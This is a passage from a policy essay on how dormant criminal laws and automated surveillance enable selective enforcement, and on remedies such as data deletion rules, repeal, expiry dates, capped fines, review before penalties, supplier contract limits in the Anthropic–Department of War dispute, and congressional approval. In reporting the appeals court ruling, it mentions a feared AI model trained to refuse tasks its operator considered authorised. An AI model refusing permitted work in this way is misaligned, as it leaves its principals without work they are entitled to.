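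Neither decision does much to limit the use of dormant laws, because a judge can issue a warrant for evidence of any crime, even one that is rarely prosecuted. Until New York repealed its adultery ban in November 2024, a detective there with good evidence of an affair could in principle have sought a warrant for the couple's phone records, though *Carpenter* would have stopped the detective from searching the whole city's phone records for affairs.

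Legislatures can go further by reserving powerful searches for serious crimes. American law has done this with wiretaps since 1968. The European Union's AI Act lets police use live facial recognition to look for suspects in public only if the crime is on a list and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. Under that rule, Moscow police could not have used live recognition to find Nikolay Glukhin for an offence that led to a €283 fine. The EU's rules on searching recorded footage are looser. This kind of limit is weak because governments decide which crimes are serious. The maximum sentence for sedition in Hong Kong was two years when police revived the offence, and the legislature has since raised it to seven, or ten if the offender worked with an outside force.

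### Data the government buys

In both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, companies had to hand over their records. In a passage quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Court said the intrusion occurred when police "demand[ed] the information". An agency that buys the same data from a broker can argue that it has demanded nothing. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think it needed a warrant to use phone location data it had bought. The Supreme Court has not decided whether that view is right.

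The agencies' best argument is that advertisers and private investigators can buy the data too, so it would be odd to bar only the government from buying it. But the government, unlike advertisers, can arrest people, and the purchase gives officials what concerned Roberts, a record of people's movements from before they were suspects.

In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. In 2025 Montana became the first state to pass a similar restriction, but a state law does not bind federal agencies. A ban on these purchases would remove the cheapest way to follow millions of phones, but it would not have helped the students who lost their visa records, since the government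 already held all the data it used against them.

### Deleting licence plate records

A government can also limit what police find by requiring records to be deleted before anyone has a reason to search them. New Hampshire requires police to delete a license plate scan within three minutes unless it matches a car they are looking for. Virginia has allowed 21 days since 2025, and Flock's usual setting is 30. If Flock's whole network made 20 billion scans a month, police could search about 1.4 million at any time under New Hampshire's rule, not counting matches, compared with about 14 billion under Virginia's and 20 billion under Flock's usual setting.

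| Time before deletion | Scans stored at any moment |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 1.4 million |
| 21 days | 14 billion |
| 30 days | 20 billion |

The Texas sergeant who looked for a woman after her abortion searched a week of records and then a month. Virginia's retention limit would have allowed the first search and most of the second, while New Hampshire's would have left him almost no records to search. Few places have copied New Hampshire's limit because it would also leave almost no records for a detective who learns of a hit-and-run the next morning.

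For prosecutors, a deletion rule works like a very short limitation period. If they have two years to bring a charge but the state deletes licence plate records after 21 days, the records can support charges for only about one thirty-fifth of the violations still open to prosecution. Deletion is therefore a good defence against a new government that wants to punish old conduct, but a poor one for a person whom officials have already chosen to target, because they can add the plate to an alert list and wait for the car to pass.

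Virginia also limits the purposes for which police can search. One permitted purpose is investigating a suspected violation of any state or local criminal law. In 2025 those laws still included a ban on adultery.

### Repealing laws that nobody uses

Repealing an unused law works regardless of how judges or police officers behave later. San Francisco used STARA, a Stanford program that lists every legal provision on a given question, to find all the reports that the city's laws required officials to write. City Attorney David Chiu then proposed ending or amending 36% of those requirements.

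This shows that a city can turn a computer-made list into a large repeal bill, but San Francisco chose an easy subject, since few voters care about official reports that nobody reads. A vote to repeal an adultery ban can look like a vote for adultery, and New York legislators avoided that risk for almost sixty years. A single bill covering hundreds of old offences might give legislators some political cover, although opponents could still attack it over one embarrassing item.

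The federal government has made more progress in counting crimes than in repealing them. The Justice Department's April 2026 report on regulatory crimes does not list every offence that Congress has written into statutes, and the next president could revoke the order that led to it. The Count the Crimes to Cut Act, which members of both parties introduced in 2025, would require a full list of statutory crimes. For each one, the department would have to give the penalty, the mental state that prosecutors must prove and the number of prosecutions in each of the previous 15 years. The prosecution figures would be especially useful because 15 years without a prosecution is a good sign that a law is dormant, but they would be just as useful to a prosecutor looking for such a law.

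A repeal or amendment also has to take effect. Hong Kong amended its sedition offence in 1997, but the amendment never took effect, so prosecutors could still use the old wording a generation later. In the United States, under a federal statute dating from 1871, people remain liable for violations committed before a law's repeal unless Congress provides otherwise. A legislature that wants to prevent late prosecutions should therefore forgive old violations in the repeal bill.

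### Expiry dates and a rule on disuse

Congress passed the Sedition Act in July 1798, making it a crime to publish false and malicious writing against the government, and set it to expire in March 1801, as President John Adams's term ended. It lapsed on schedule, but prosecutors had already convicted newspaper editors under it. The same Congress passed the Logan Act in January 1799 without an expiry date, and politicians still threaten their opponents with it.

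Expiry dates require a law's supporters to find the votes to keep it, instead of leaving its opponents to find the votes to repeal it. Applying them to the whole criminal code would be harder. If the 1,983 federal provisions identified by STARA each expired after ten years, Congress would have to consider about 200 a year, or four a week. It would probably renew most of them together without reading them, much as Connecticut twice re-enacted its contraceptive ban in general revisions of its statutes. Expiry dates therefore make most sense for new laws that give officials unusual powers. Putting one on a ban on murder would only create a risk that a deadlocked legislature would let the ban lapse.

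A legislature could adopt its own rule on disuse. For example, if prosecutors had won no conviction under a statute for 25 years, they could not bring another case until legislators confirmed the statute in a separate vote. This rule would be easier to apply than West Virginia's *Printz* test, which requires a court to decide whether people broke the law openly and whether officials had a clear policy of ignoring it.

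Such a rule would have suspended the Logan Act long ago. It would have stopped Hong Kong's first new sedition cases, at least until the legislature voted. But it would also have suspended the Washington acts that Mary Church Terrell relied on in 1950, and a Congress with many segregationist members might well have refused to confirm them. Legislators could exempt laws against discrimination, but they would have to anticipate the need. They would also have to exempt laws that nobody is convicted under because everyone obeys them. A prosecutor could also keep any statute in force by obtaining one guilty plea every 24 years.

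New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Hawaii have adopted versions of a provision in the Model Penal Code, a template that American legal scholars published in 1962. It lets judges dismiss a charge if the conduct was within a "customary license or tolerance", without declaring the whole statute unenforceable. But dismissal comes too late to prevent a police stop, so the rule does little for a cyclist whom an officer stops over a missing bell in order to search him.

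### Lower fines when detection rises

Legislators can also reduce a penalty when they make it easier to impose. California did this in a 2023 law that let six cities try speed cameras. The camera fine is a civil penalty that puts no points on the driver's licence, and it is much less than drivers usually pay in fines and fees for a ticket from an officer.

| Speed above the limit | Ticket from an officer, roughly | Camera fine |
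|---|---|---|
| 11 to 15 mph | $240 | $50 |
| 16 to 25 mph | $370 | $100 |
| 26 mph or more | $490 | $200 |

Drivers on low incomes can pay less, while anyone going 100 mph or more owes $500. New cameras issue only warnings for their first 60 days, which helps keep drivers from collecting several fines before they know enforcement has changed. The programme expires in 2032 unless the legislature renews it.

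The cut in the fine is still small compared with the possible rise in detection. If officers catch one violation in 1,000, a $240 ticket gives an expected penalty of 24 cents per violation. If cameras catch half, a $50 fine gives an expected penalty of $25, about 100 times as much. California would have to lower the fine to 48 cents to keep the expected penalty the same. The legislature had good reason not to, since it wanted people to slow down. A city that only wants to collect what it always has should lower its fines much further or cap what one person can owe in a month.

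A cap on total fines would have greatly helped immigrants facing demands for $1.8 million at $998 a day. It would also have helped the owner of the New York Audi with 259 speeding tickets, so a legislature might reasonably exclude conduct that endangers other people from the cap. Lower fines would do little to protect a critic whose charge carries prison or deportation.

### Review before a penalty

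Requiring a person to check each penalty restores some of the work that automation removed. Whether this protects anyone depends on what the reviewer has to check. An immigration officer imposes each of the $998-a-day fines, but does so before hearing from the person fined.

The US Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 is a better model. A federal agency that matches records to check who qualifies for benefits generally cannot stop someone's payments based on a match alone. It must first verify the information independently, tell the person what it found and allow time to respond, normally 30 days. If the match concerns income, the agency must confirm how much the person received and when.

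That last requirement is almost exactly what Robodebt failed to meet, since its software only estimated when people had earned their money. An Australian version, properly enforced, would have stopped the scheme. The American Act covers only citizens and permanent residents, so it did not protect the foreign students whom officials found through the crime database in 2025.

Review works best against false accusations. A careful reviewer will usually approve an accurate charge under a valid law. Tam Tak-chi, for example, had a full trial in Hong Kong, and the judge sent him to prison because he had said what prosecutors accused him of saying.

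### Anthropic and the Department of War

A company that supplies an AI system can also restrict how officials use it. Anthropic tried this in 2026, and the dispute that followed is the main test so far of whether a supplier's restrictions can hold.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see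 how the department used Claude.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that AI had changed what surveillance of Americans could achieve "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The gap in the law on purchased data is an example.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. Hegseth warned that the government might instead declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to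 stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Anthropic was the first American company to receive this label, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

The government had used two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers, but found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after delivery. It had also kept negotiating a contract after calling the company a danger, which Lin thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

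On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Even without a back door to the current model, a company could in principle train a later version to refuse such tasks. Lin answered that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

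The department can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The California case is also still on appeal.

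The department has not waited for the courts. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It had stopped using Claude by 5 October, according to a Korean account of a BBC report (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work hours after the government acted against Anthropic. According to NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), OpenAI said it had sought similar protections but later had to amend the agreement, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The amended wording that OpenAI published prohibits deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies.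 As written, this closes the gap that *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* left, at least for one supplier and one department. However, it covers only deliberate tracking, so an agency could describe a search as foreign intelligence work that happened to include Americans.

### Should a company set such limits?

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the department's position is that it, rather than a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. A company with a veto might use it for worse purposes than preventing surveillance, such as favouring one party or winning better terms. It could also change its mind mid-war. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

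Anthropic's supporters reply that a supplier who states its terms openly has no veto, because the customer can go elsewhere, as the department did within about seven months. A developer also knows its model's failures better than the buyer does. Dean Ball and Dwarkesh Patel joined a brief supporting the company, and 149 former judges supported it in a separate filing. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

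The supporters are right that a company should be free to refuse a contract without being officially labeled a security threat. But elected institutions should settle the limits on surveillance, as the department argues, and if only one company had a sufficiently capable model, its terms would work like a veto. The department quickly replaced Claude, which shows how little a single refusal achieves. If every leading company insisted on the same terms, the limits would be more effective, but the objection to unelected power would also be stronger.

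Anthropic's limits would not have prevented most of the revivals that worry people. A limit on mass surveillance would not cover checking 100 critics for violations of the criminal code, because that is targeted surveillance. A restriction that protects Americans may not protect foreign students or non-citizens who have to register. A clause permitting all lawful uses would permit enforcing a dormant law, because the law is still valid.

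### Approval by Congress

Some scholars have proposed that agencies should need approval from Congress before they deploy AI on a large scale, so that the decision isn't left to the president alone. Congress set a similar limit in 2003 on Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge collections of personal records for signs of terrorism. It barred the government from using the project against Americans without specific authorisation. Later that year it ended the project's funding, although some of the research continued at intelligence agencies.

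To work today, the rule would have to block a system unless Congress passed a law approving it, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot give one chamber the power to cancel an agency's decision. The rule would also have to define which systems need approval. A definition based on advanced AI would miss Robodebt and the student visa checks, which used much simpler methods. A better test would be how many people a system searches or penalises, whatever software it uses.

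Congressional approval would force a public debate before agencies came to depend on a system. It would offer less protection when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, and it would not stop officials from later using an approved system for a different purpose. American cities have tried similar rules. Since 2019, San Francisco has required its elected supervisors to approve police surveillance equipment. They have approved most requests, but the process requires the police to publish rules for each device.

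### Why obeying the law is not enough

Suppose an agency gives an AI agent 100 names and asks for every offence each person may have committed. The agent has learned to refuse illegal orders. It searches only records that the agency may lawfully use, finds real violations by 40 people and drafts accurate charges. Several of the charges rely on statutes that nobody has used for decades, but the agent never has a clear reason to stop.

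Prosecuting the 100 people would still violate the First Amendment if an official chose them because they had criticised the president. But the official does not have to tell the agent why. An agent could usefully refuse an open instruction to find charges against critics, but it could not reliably recognise the same instruction if it came as a spreadsheet of names.

Developers could make matters worse by teaching the agent that obeying the law means pursuing every violation it finds. The agent would then lack the discretion that has kept many harsh statutes from doing harm. An agency could tell it to leave dormant laws alone or to send such cases to a senior lawyer, but the agency could quickly withdraw that instruction. The restriction would be stronger if a legislature wrote it into law, because a law-following agent would then have to obey it.

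Software can record everything it does, so a legislature could require it to log who supplied each list, which people it searched, which violations it found, and which of those violations officials decided not to charge. The legislature could also let judges inspect the log when a defendant alleges unfair selection. The defendants in *Armstrong* lost because they could not show that prosecutors had passed over similar people of another race, and a log of this kind would list those people.
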